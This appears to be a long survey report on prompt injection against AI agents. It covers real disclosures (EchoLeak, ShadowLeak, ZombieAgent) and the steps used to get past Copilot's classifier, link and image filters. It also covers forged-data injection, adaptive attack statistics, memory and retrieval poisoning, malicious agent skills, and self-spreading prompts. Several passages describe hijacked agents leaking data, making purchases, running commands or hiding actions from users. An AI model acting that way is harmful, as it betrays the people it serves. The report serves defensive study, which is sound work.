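OpenAI finds that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through plausible lies. An email about a compliance check may contain no strange commands, so a filter has to determine whether the email's claims are true, often without the necessary information.

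### Three conditions for data theft

Willison identifies three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta".

Removing any one of them stops the theft in the accounting example. An assistant that reads only public tax guidance has no confidential data to leak. If it reads only documents the partners wrote, the attacker can't plant instructions in what it reads. If it reads everything but can neither send messages nor load anything from the web, the planted paragraph may distort its summary, but Harlow's return stays inside the firm.

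These features are hard to separate because they also make assistants useful. A mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content, so an assistant that can read it and send email has all three features. Willison also warns about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, because it encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers. Each tool might be safe alone, but no single vendor can check the combination.

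The three conditions apply to data theft, but other kinds of harm do not require all three. An agent that can delete files or make purchases could do damage without access to any secrets. Under OpenAI's broader test, an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context).

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that can search an employee's email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that they could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that an attacker needed no access to Copilot itself.

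The employee didn't have to open the email. When they later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's message along with genuine documents. The message made Copilot choose sensitive information from its context and put it in the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data out. Security researchers call such attacks zero-click because the victim doesn't have to click anything.

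Microsoft had safeguards at several of these stages. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the team got past them:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The email never mentioned AI and was worded as if its instructions were for the human recipient, so the classifier missed it.
- Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it failed to recognise some ways of writing them.
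- The browser would load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft service that would pass a request on to any other server.

The email also covered many common office topics so that Copilot would retrieve it for a wide range of questions, and it kept Copilot from citing the email as a source.

Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

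### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

A week after the EchoLeak announcement, the security company Radware told OpenAI about a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could browse the web and, if the user allowed it, read a Gmail inbox. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and wait for the user to ask for a summary of the day's messages. The agent would then look up personal details in the inbox and open a web address that contained them.

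Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) emphasises that the data left from OpenAI's servers. The agent made the request there, so the data never crossed the employer's network. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the employee's own browser made the final request, so the employer had some chance of seeing or blocking it.

The simplest version of the attack worked about half the time. Radware then made the request sound urgent and disguised the attacker's site as a staff directory, and later reported success in every repeated test. OpenAI has since published an email that appears to be a version of the same attack. That email worked 50% of the time in testing.

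OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August 2025, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, and Radware knew of no real attacks that had used it. After the fix, ChatGPT would open web addresses only as it had received them, so an injected instruction could no longer make it add a name or a salary to an address.

On 26 September, the Radware researcher Zvika Babo reported a way round the new rule. The rule controlled what the agent could write in an address, but the agent could still convey information by choosing which addresses to open. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Babo used this to extract data from Gmail, and argues that the same approach would work with other connected services such as Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. Babo also planted instructions in ChatGPT's saved memory and showed how an attack could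 spread to a victim's contacts. OpenAI fixed these flaws on 16 December, and Radware published them on 8 January 2026.

Later that month, OpenAI described a stricter safeguard. ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. Otherwise, ChatGPT has to try another site or warn the user before opening the address. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. OpenAI says the safeguard protects only against leaks through the address itself and doesn't make a page's content trustworthy.

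Both the August rule and the stricter safeguard restrict the third of Willison's conditions, a way for data to leave. Willison found that vendors had fixed most earlier flaws of this kind in the same way. A firm rule about web addresses is easier to write than one about which instructions a model will follow, but the rule has to cover every route by which data can leave.

### Agent data injection

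An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions, by forging facts that the agent has reason to trust, such as the name of an email's sender. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) introduced this attack.

When the accounting firm's assistant searches the mailbox, the email tool returns each message as a set of labelled fields. The mail system fills in the sender's address, but the sender writes the body and can put anything in it. An attacker could write a body that appears to end one message and begin another, with Mr Harlow's address in the second message's sender field. The model may then interpret the text as two emails, even though the tool handles it as a single email from the attacker.

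Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the finished tax return to the address in Harlow's latest email. The forged message contains a new address, and the assistant sends the return there. It does what the employee asked but relies on a false record of who wrote the message.

Choi and colleagues express the difference with a comparison. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text. In each case the attacker can add A only to U, but the model behaves almost as if A were somewhere else:

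Ordinary injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

Agent data injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

SQL injection depends on exact punctuation because a database follows strict rules about where one field ends and the next begins. Models interpret punctuation more loosely. GPT-5.2 still accepted the forged fields in 43% of tests when curly quotation marks replaced the correct ones, and in 39% when dollar signs did. Stripping out every character that might work in an attack would also damage web addresses and file names that the agent needs to read.

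On shopping pages, a fake product review made browsing agents, including Claude in Chrome, press a "Buy Now" button when they were trying to load more reviews. This attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gave each button a random identifier that the attacker couldn't predict. Three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, ran an attacker's command because it seemed to come from a project's maintainer, whose advice the user had told them to follow. The agents asked the user for approval first, but repeated the false claim that the command came from the maintainer.

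Choi and colleagues classify the attack as a new kind of indirect prompt injection. It has the same point of entry as other kinds and can do the same damage, but it doesn't fit definitions that require planted instructions, including OpenAI's and the one in Damianakis and Psounis. A definition that covered any misleading content would be too broad, since it would include every false statement on the web. Choi and colleagues instead require that the attacker break a boundary the agent relies on, for example by making the model misread part of an email's body as the mail system's own record. A sender who only lies in the body of an email doesn't meet that requirement.

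The distinction matters for defence. The researchers tested an agent running on GPT-5.2 in simulated workplaces. Ordinary injections succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts with any of the defences, and in only 0.2% with no added defence, but attacks with forged data did far better:

| Added defence | Success rate of 108 forged-data attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter that looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
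| Second model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% |
| Rules limiting what each tool may do | 22.2% |
| Strict tracking of where all data came from | 0% |

The filter detected 326 of 935 ordinary injections but none of the 108 forgeries, because they contained no instructions. The second model did little better, since an agent fooled in this way still appears to be doing the user's task. Random codes helped when the attacker had to forge a particular field, but they didn't stop an attacker from adding a fake transaction to a list the agent was totalling. Strict tracking stopped every attack but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

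## How well AI agents resist prompt injection

Published success rates for prompt injection range from 0% to almost 100%, sometimes for the same model. Much of this spread comes from what the testers counted, how hard the attacker tried and which defences the testers left on.

### What a success rate measures

A rate per attempt is the share of individual tries that work. A rate per scenario is the share of test situations in which at least one try works. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

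1 − (1 − p)^n

If each prompt injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A model that resists 99% of attempts could therefore still fail in most scenarios where an attacker can try 100 times.

Real prompt injection attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others and successes are concentrated in the easy ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario, of which 0.5% succeeded. Independent attempts with that success rate would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but the attackers broke 13, or 35%. They also chose which scenarios to work on, so uneven effort probably explains part of the gap.

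Attackers also learn from their failures, which improves their later attempts. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to a target, either as separate tries or as a sequence in which it could see the target's earlier responses. The attacker succeeded in more scenarios when it used the sequence, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

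A fixed attack uses the same text every time, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target's defence and can succeed far more often. In two tests described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection planted one fixed message in the results of an agent's tools. Three models with openly released weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, followed it in at most 0.2% of episodes. In the same month, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used adaptive attacks on these models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* and broke 99 of 100 scenarios for each.

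Testers may attack either a bare model or a whole product, including its filters, approval steps and limits on tools. Wallace and colleagues test bare models and note that this gives higher success rates than real attackers would get.

### Twelve defences that failed in 2025

By 2025, researchers had published many defences that blocked nearly every attack in fixed test sets. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve of these defences. Their programs wrote attack texts, scored how close each came to working, and used the scores to write better ones. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

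Four of the twelve were aimed at jailbreaks or at simpler tasks than an agent's. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra text in the prompt that stresses the user's request | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Over 90% |
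| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | A second run with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Against fixed attacks, by contrast, success rates were as low as 1% for the two prompting defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

Two examples show why the defences did not generalise. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to keep the model focused on it. The successful attacks presented the malicious action as a step that the request required, so repeating the request did not stop them. MELON runs the agent a second time and asks it only to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as coming from planted text. Attackers who knew this wrote instructions that did not apply when the agent was only summarising.

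Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

### The public competition

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public competition in late 2025 with several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%).

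Each scenario began with an agent partway through an ordinary task. The contestant controlled part of one email, file or web page that the agent was about to read. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the contestant had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, the attack counted only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened, since many users see only that reply.

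Contestants successfully attacked every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which contestants broke in all 37 scenarios that counted. Attacks succeeded more often against agents using ordinary software tools (4.8%) than against agents operating a computer through its screen (3.1%) or writing code (2.5%). For every model, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

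More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between capability and attack success rate was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than capability.

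The team also tried 2,679 successful attacks on models other than the ones they had originally broken. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks that broke weak ones will therefore overestimate its resistance to prompt injection.

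Contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. But the bound holds only for attackers of similar skill and persistence, and most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Replayed attacks succeeded slightly less often against Kimi K2 with reasoning (30%) than without it (35%).

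### Results for newer models

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to Reflection's list. The major developers report much lower attack success rates for their newer models.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports results from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The success rates against two related models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were 2.6% and 2.8%. When Opus 5 ran as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card from September 2026, reports further improvement in the next models.

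Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a good result, but some attacks could still succeed. If attackers could break 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still show no successful attacks about one time in 20.

When Wallace and colleagues reran the attacks in the 2025 competition's dataset, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition. But contestants wrote those attacks for other models, and someone attacking a new model would write new ones. GPT-5.6 did less well against a selection of the strongest attacks from OpenAI's own attacking model and in kinds of task left out of its training, resisting between just over half and 89% of attacks.

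### Google DeepMind's test with teams of attackers

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked in November 2026 whether the low rates meant that developers had solved the problem. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent had tools from two unrelated fields. For example, a user might ask the agent to book a tutoring session, and the booking confirmation would contain planted instructions to record blood pressure readings in a health app. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the tool the attacker intended and every detail matched the attacker's instructions exactly or almost exactly.

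The target actions were deliberately harmless. A model might refuse to email out a password because the action looks like theft, even if it has treated the planted text as a legitimate instruction. With a harmless action, the test measures only whether the model follows text that has no authority. Success rates for openly harmful goals may therefore be lower. But Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker can combine innocent steps into a harmful result, such as listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which together amount to ransomware.

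For each scenario, 16 copies of an attacking model worked in eight teams of two. Each copy could test 20 candidate texts on the target, or 320 in total. The copies saw how well each text had done, shared notes and could look up the best texts found so far. They began with a list of general strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. They could not see the target's reasoning, and the tests ran without the filters and other defences that normally surround Gemini.

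The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon:

| Target | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

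Gemini 4 Argon was far more robust than the older Gemini models. Attackers still broke 13 scenarios with the first 150 queries and another 21 with the next 170, so they would probably have broken more with a larger query budget.

Stronger models were also better attackers. In the main comparison, which allowed 150 queries, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash broke none of the scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, and only Argon itself broke any. Averaged over all seven targets, resistance was 42.1% when Gemini 3.6 Flash attacked and 23.1% when Argon did.

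Kurakin and colleagues read the attackers' transcripts and found that Argon checked the shared results more often than the other attackers and moved sooner to promising approaches. It was also better at making the unrelated action look necessary for the user's task, and at rewording a text that had made the target suspicious. Among five attacking models, those with higher scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, generally broke more scenarios. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that as models get better at hacking, they will also write better prompt injections.

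The results in the table may understate what a persistent attacker could do, because the list of strategies stayed the same. In another experiment, Argon started with an empty list and added to it after each success. Gemini 3.8 Flash then resisted 150 queries in 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% when the list stayed empty.

One small test left Google's outer defences on. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks with malicious goals, and succeeded in 6 of them with 25 queries per scenario. That rate is low, but the scenarios, attacker and number of queries all differed from those in the main experiment, so the test doesn't show how much the outer defences contributed.

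### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted content. One such model, MetaSecAlign, failed in 2025 because it was trained on a fixed set of attacks and learned to resist only similar ones. Nasr and colleagues argue from experience with image classifiers that training makes a model robust only if the attacks keep improving during training.

OpenAI's GPT-Red applies this idea through self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. In each round, the attacker receives a task and a place to plant text, such as the body of an email. It tries out texts on a defender and submits one. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the malicious goal. The defender earns one for completing the user's task despite the attack, so it cannot win by refusing to do anything. Automatic checks reject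 attacks that change something a real outsider could not reach.

As the defenders improve, old tricks stop earning rewards and the attacker must find new ones. OpenAI used many defenders because, with only one, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. The training took about as much computing power as the main reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

When attacking GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the 2025 competition, GPT-Red succeeded in far more of them than the human contestants had. Wallace and colleagues also tested it on a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that takes messages from customers. After rehearsing in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 for sale at the same price, and to cancel another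 customer's order.

Attackers can rehearse in private, which affects how to interpret all tests that allow hundreds of queries. Emailing an accounting firm 320 times will attract attention, but an attacker who knows which model the firm uses can make the 320 attempts on a private account and then send the firm one email.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked successive models in the competition's scenarios, its average success rate fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT-5.6, without any outer defences. That rate can't be compared with the 34% of scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon failed, because the attackers, goals and counting methods differed. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

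### Filters and warnings

A filter is a separate model that checks text before the agent reads it, or checks the agent's output. It is easy to add because the agent doesn't change, but it can miss attacks that look like ordinary business text. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, one attack that got past a filter looked like a routine company rule about deleting temporary files. A filter strict enough to block such a note would also block many genuine ones. Stacking several filters didn't stop the attacks either, although the team still considers them useful against unsophisticated attackers.

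An even simpler defence is to add a warning to the prompt. Reflection wrote a short policy telling the agent to treat tool output as data and ignore any instructions in it. In Reflection's first test, the fixed attack's success rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1% against Inkling 1T, and from 32.5% to 5.2% against GPT-OSS-120B. With the warning, the share of ordinary tasks that models completed changed by between −5.2 and +6.6 percentage points, and the average change was close to zero.

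Reflection cautions that these results apply to one fixed attack. The prompting defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had looked just as good before anyone attacked them adaptively.

### Designs that limit what untrusted content can do

Designers can also assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and restrict what happens next. Kurakin and colleagues cite two such designs, CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues) and FIDES (Costa and colleagues). Both take ideas from older computer security and use ordinary code, rather than a model's judgement, to decide what is allowed.

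One approach separates planning from reading. Suppose an employee asks the accounting firm's assistant to send Mr Harlow his finished tax return. One model sees only this request and writes a plan to look up Harlow's address in the client records, fetch the return and send it. A second model, with no access to tools, reads any emails the plan calls for and outputs only specific items, such as a date. Text in an email can make the second model output the wrong date, but it can't add a step to the plan.

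Information-flow control goes further by attaching labels to data. The program marks the tax return as confidential and anything from an outside email as untrusted, and each result inherits the labels of everything that went into it. Before the assistant sends an email, ordinary code checks the labels against a rule, such as "never send confidential data to an address that came from an untrusted source", and the rule applies however persuasive the attacker's text is.

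This is a much stronger guarantee than a low attack success rate, but it applies only to what the rules cover. An attacker could still make the assistant write a misleading summary, because a summary of an untrusted email is supposed to depend on that email. Someone must also write the rules and label the data correctly, and an attacker could exploit a gap in either.

The larger problem is that the agent becomes less useful. If the employee instead asks the assistant to do whatever Harlow's latest email requests, no one can write the plan without reading the email. The program must then refuse, ask the employee, or let untrusted text influence the next action. In Choi and colleagues' experiments on forged data, strict tracking of this kind stopped every attack, but the agent completed less than half as many ordinary tasks.

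### Can prompt injection be solved?

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's report on Opus 5. The argument is that a model has only a learned tendency to tell instructions from data, and testing can't prove that this tendency will always hold. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

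Measured resistance to prompt injection has risen quickly, including in tests that use the same attacker against different models. One such attacker succeeded in 99% of scenarios with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 34% with Gemini 4 Argon. It wrote new attacks for each model, so outdated attacks can't explain the drop.

These positions are compatible. Training has made attacks on the best models much harder, and may soon make them too expensive for most attackers. But a measured rate holds only for attackers like those in the test. If the newest Gemini had been tested only against its predecessors, its resistance within 150 queries would have been 100%. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should combine several layers of defence rather than rely on the model alone.

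How much this matters depends on the harm a single successful attack could do. A well-trained model with a filter may be good enough if the accounting firm's assistant can only display summaries to staff. But if the assistant can send tax returns to strangers, the evidence supports requiring a rule in ordinary code, or an employee's approval, before anything leaves the firm.

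## Attacks that persist or spread between agents

A prompt injection normally ends with the task it hijacks, once the planted text leaves the model's context. Some attacks persist beyond the session in which they began, and some spread from one compromised system to others.

An attack can persist without spreading, or spread without persisting. If a planted email makes an accounting firm's assistant save a false note that misleads it for months, the attack persists but stays in one deployment. If the email instead makes the assistant send the same instructions to a client, whose assistant follows them, the attack has spread, even if both assistants clear their contexts that evening.

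An attack can reach many victims without spreading between them. A web page that hijacks a thousand browsing assistants compromises each one directly, and it compromises no more once its owner takes it down.

### An agent's memory

An assistant can seem to remember earlier conversations because its software saves facts, summaries or past plans, searches them when a new request arrives, and adds what it finds to the model's context.

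Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe GhostWriter, an attack on these notes. In the accounting example, an attacker might email the firm to say that Mr Harlow has a new address, and the assistant would save this as a fact. If an employee asked the assistant weeks later to send Harlow his tax return, it would find the note and use the attacker's address, even if the original email had been deleted by then.

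The researchers built five existing memory systems into an office assistant and ran each with four models. Each assistant first processed a simulated work week of emails, meetings and changing deadlines. They then tried each of 16 attacks five times, sending them as emails or calendar invitations. The attacker could not see the memory or choose the user's later request, but could reword the message until it closely resembled ordinary emails on the likely topic of that request.

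The assistants stored the planted content about 98% of the time. When a later search brought it back, they acted on it about 60% of the time. The least vulnerable memory system, which saved past plans as examples to learn from rather than as facts, had a rate of 28% to 63% depending on the model. These were research systems running on small or inexpensive models, so the rates may not apply to commercial assistants.

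One detector trained to find prompt injections caught none of the attacks. A general-purpose model asked to look for injections caught 85% of the emails that gave orders, but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

Torres and colleagues also tested a defence in which a model scores each possible memory before the assistant saves it, based partly on how trustworthy its source is. The strictest version reduced storage of planted content to 15% on average with three of the models, but only to 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. Adding a second check at retrieval brought the attacks' overall success rate below 12% for those three models and to 20% for Llama. None of the attacks was designed to get around the defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

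An assistant could avoid the problem by remembering less, but it would be less helpful. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit.

### A searchable document store

An attack can persist without the assistant saving anything if the attacker can add a file to a store that the assistant searches. The file stays there until someone removes it, but it has an effect only when a search returns it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this attack knowledge poisoning.

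The best-known experiment is PoisonedRAG, which Wei Zou and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then writes a few passages that must meet two conditions. The search has to rank them near the top, and the model has to believe them:

chance of success = chance that the search returns a planted passage × chance that the model then adopts its answer

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) explains that an attacker who doesn't know how the search works can still meet the first condition by beginning each passage with the question itself. A passage aimed at the accounting firm might start with "What is the deadline for correcting a return?" and then give the wrong date.

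Zou and colleagues reported that planting five passages per question succeeded about 90% of the time in stores of millions of texts. A later reproduction found that success declined as a store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. Both results can be right if success depends on how many genuine passages answer the same question. A search returns only a few passages, so five planted ones can crowd out two genuine ones in a store of any size, but may not crowd out fifty.

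Each set of passages affects only one question and others like it. An attacker using five passages per question would need 500 to corrupt the answers to 100 unrelated questions. The attack in *ToxicRAG* (2026) is designed to need only one document per question, which has to satisfy both conditions on its own.

### Add-ons

Many agents let users install skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts for the agent to run. The agent loads a skill whenever it seems relevant to a task, so a malicious skill can affect many sessions.

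Criminals have already used this method. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub, the main skill marketplace for the personal agent OpenClaw. By 5 February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, API keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. Publishing a skill required only one instruction file and an account more than a week old.

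*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from real marketplaces and found that 607 (86.3%) included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. A skill for converting documents, for example, might require a "helper" that is really malware. The malware can stay on the computer after the user deletes the skill.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary enormously:

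- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious by their behaviour, or 0.16%. One actor was behind 54.1% of the activity. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.
- *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a count by the technology company Cisco of over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of that marketplace.
- *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit in which 26.1% of 31,132 skills had at least one vulnerability.

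The last figure can include skills that honest authors wrote with a weakness in them, so it is not a rate of malicious skills. The first two differ partly because one covers several marketplaces and the other a single marketplace that attackers had flooded. Attackers also republish the same skill under new names, and *Technical Report* (2026) counts these copies separately in its total of 76 confirmed malicious skills. All these figures count uploaded skills, not installations.

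### Multi-stage attacks from 2023 to 2026

Security engineers often divide an attack into stages called a kill chain, because a defender who blocks one stage may stop the rest. In January 2026, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, applied this method to 36 published attacks on AI applications. They report that "at least twenty-one" had four or more of their seven stages, although their breakdown by year adds up to 22. Their list of incidents gives the following totals for those 22:

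| Stage | What happens | Attacks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The planted text enters the model's context | 22 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets past the model's restrictions | 22 |
| Reconnaissance | The hijacked model looks for useful data and tools | 1 |
| Persistence | The attack survives beyond one response | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions | 2 |
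| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attack does its damage, such as stealing data | 22 |

All 22 were demonstrations or disclosures by researchers, and none was a known criminal attack. The clearest case of lost money among all 36 had only three stages. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency, in a public contest that invited people to try.

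Brodt and colleagues found no attacks with four or more stages in 2023, seven in 2024, and 15 from 2025 to January 2026. Researchers were finding more elaborate attacks on more capable products, but the counts don't show that criminals were using them.

The paper also defines lateral movement to include more than spread between agents or users. Four of the 11 cases depended on the assistant's existing permissions, such as permission to open other applications on the same device. Only four involved instructions that copied themselves to other agents or users.

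### When an attack can keep spreading

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that each infected person causes. For an attack on AI agents,

R = contacts per day × chance that a contact passes the attack on × days until clean-up

Suppose a compromised assistant sends messages to 20 other assistants a day, each message has a 1% chance of compromising its recipient, and someone cleans up the assistant after three days. R is then 20 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.6. The first system infects 0.6 others on average, those infect 0.36, and so on, for an average total of

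1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 systems

With 40 contacts a day, R is 1.2, so each round of infections is on average larger than the last. The outbreak can grow until it runs out of new systems to infect or someone intervenes, but it may also die out early by chance. About 69% of outbreaks with an R of 1.2 die out this way if the number of new infections per system follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events.

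Only contacts that the attack can infect count towards R. A person who reads a planted message will usually ignore it, but an assistant might obey it. If an assistant sends 40 messages a day and other assistants read half of them, it has 20 relevant contacts and R is 0.6. If assistants read three-quarters of the messages, R rises to 0.9 and the average outbreak grows from 2.5 systems to 10, even though the models are no easier to fool. R exceeds 1 when assistants read more than about 83% of the messages.

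The relevant figure is the share of agents among a particular agent's contacts. Agents may be common among the firms it deals with even if they are rare in the whole economy.

Links between groups of agents can also raise R above 1. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an example with invented numbers. A compromised agent in a well-connected group infects an average of 0.75 agents in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated group. A compromised agent in the isolated group infects an average of 0.45 agents in its own group and 0.55 in the well-connected group. An outbreak confined to either group would die out, but R for the two groups combined is about 1.09.

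Shared forums are riskier still because one post can reach every agent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculates that on a forum where every trading agent reads every post, even the most resistant model it examined would pass the threshold with more than ten agents. Making agents ten times harder to infect doesn't reduce the spread if each post also reaches ten times as many agents.

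### Laboratory tests of self-spreading prompts

A self-spreading prompt instructs the model that reads it to copy the prompt into something another model will read. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated one called Morris II, which spread between simulated email assistants. When an assistant retrieved the malicious email while writing a message, it copied the instructions into the new message. A self-spreading prompt relies on the victims' assistants, whereas the malware in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) uses its own model to break into computers.

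*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether an attack could spread between assistants that never communicate directly. In 36 simulated settings, 3 to 12 people exchanged files and asked their own assistants to read and write them. One file contained the attack. For the attack to spread, an assistant that read this file had to save the attacker's message in memory, then put it into an unrelated file that someone else's assistant would later read.

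Copies made from memory deteriorated at each step, so in the main experiments the planted text also told each assistant to send its new files through the attacker's server. The server added a fresh copy of the attack. The researchers ran each setting twice with each of four models:

| Model | Runs in which the first file infected any assistant | Runs with a chain of at least four infections | Average share of assistants infected |
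|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 76% | 98% |

In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three planted files, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 77% of those running the other models. Assistants infected early infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others each, and that average fell below 1 as fewer uninfected assistants remained.

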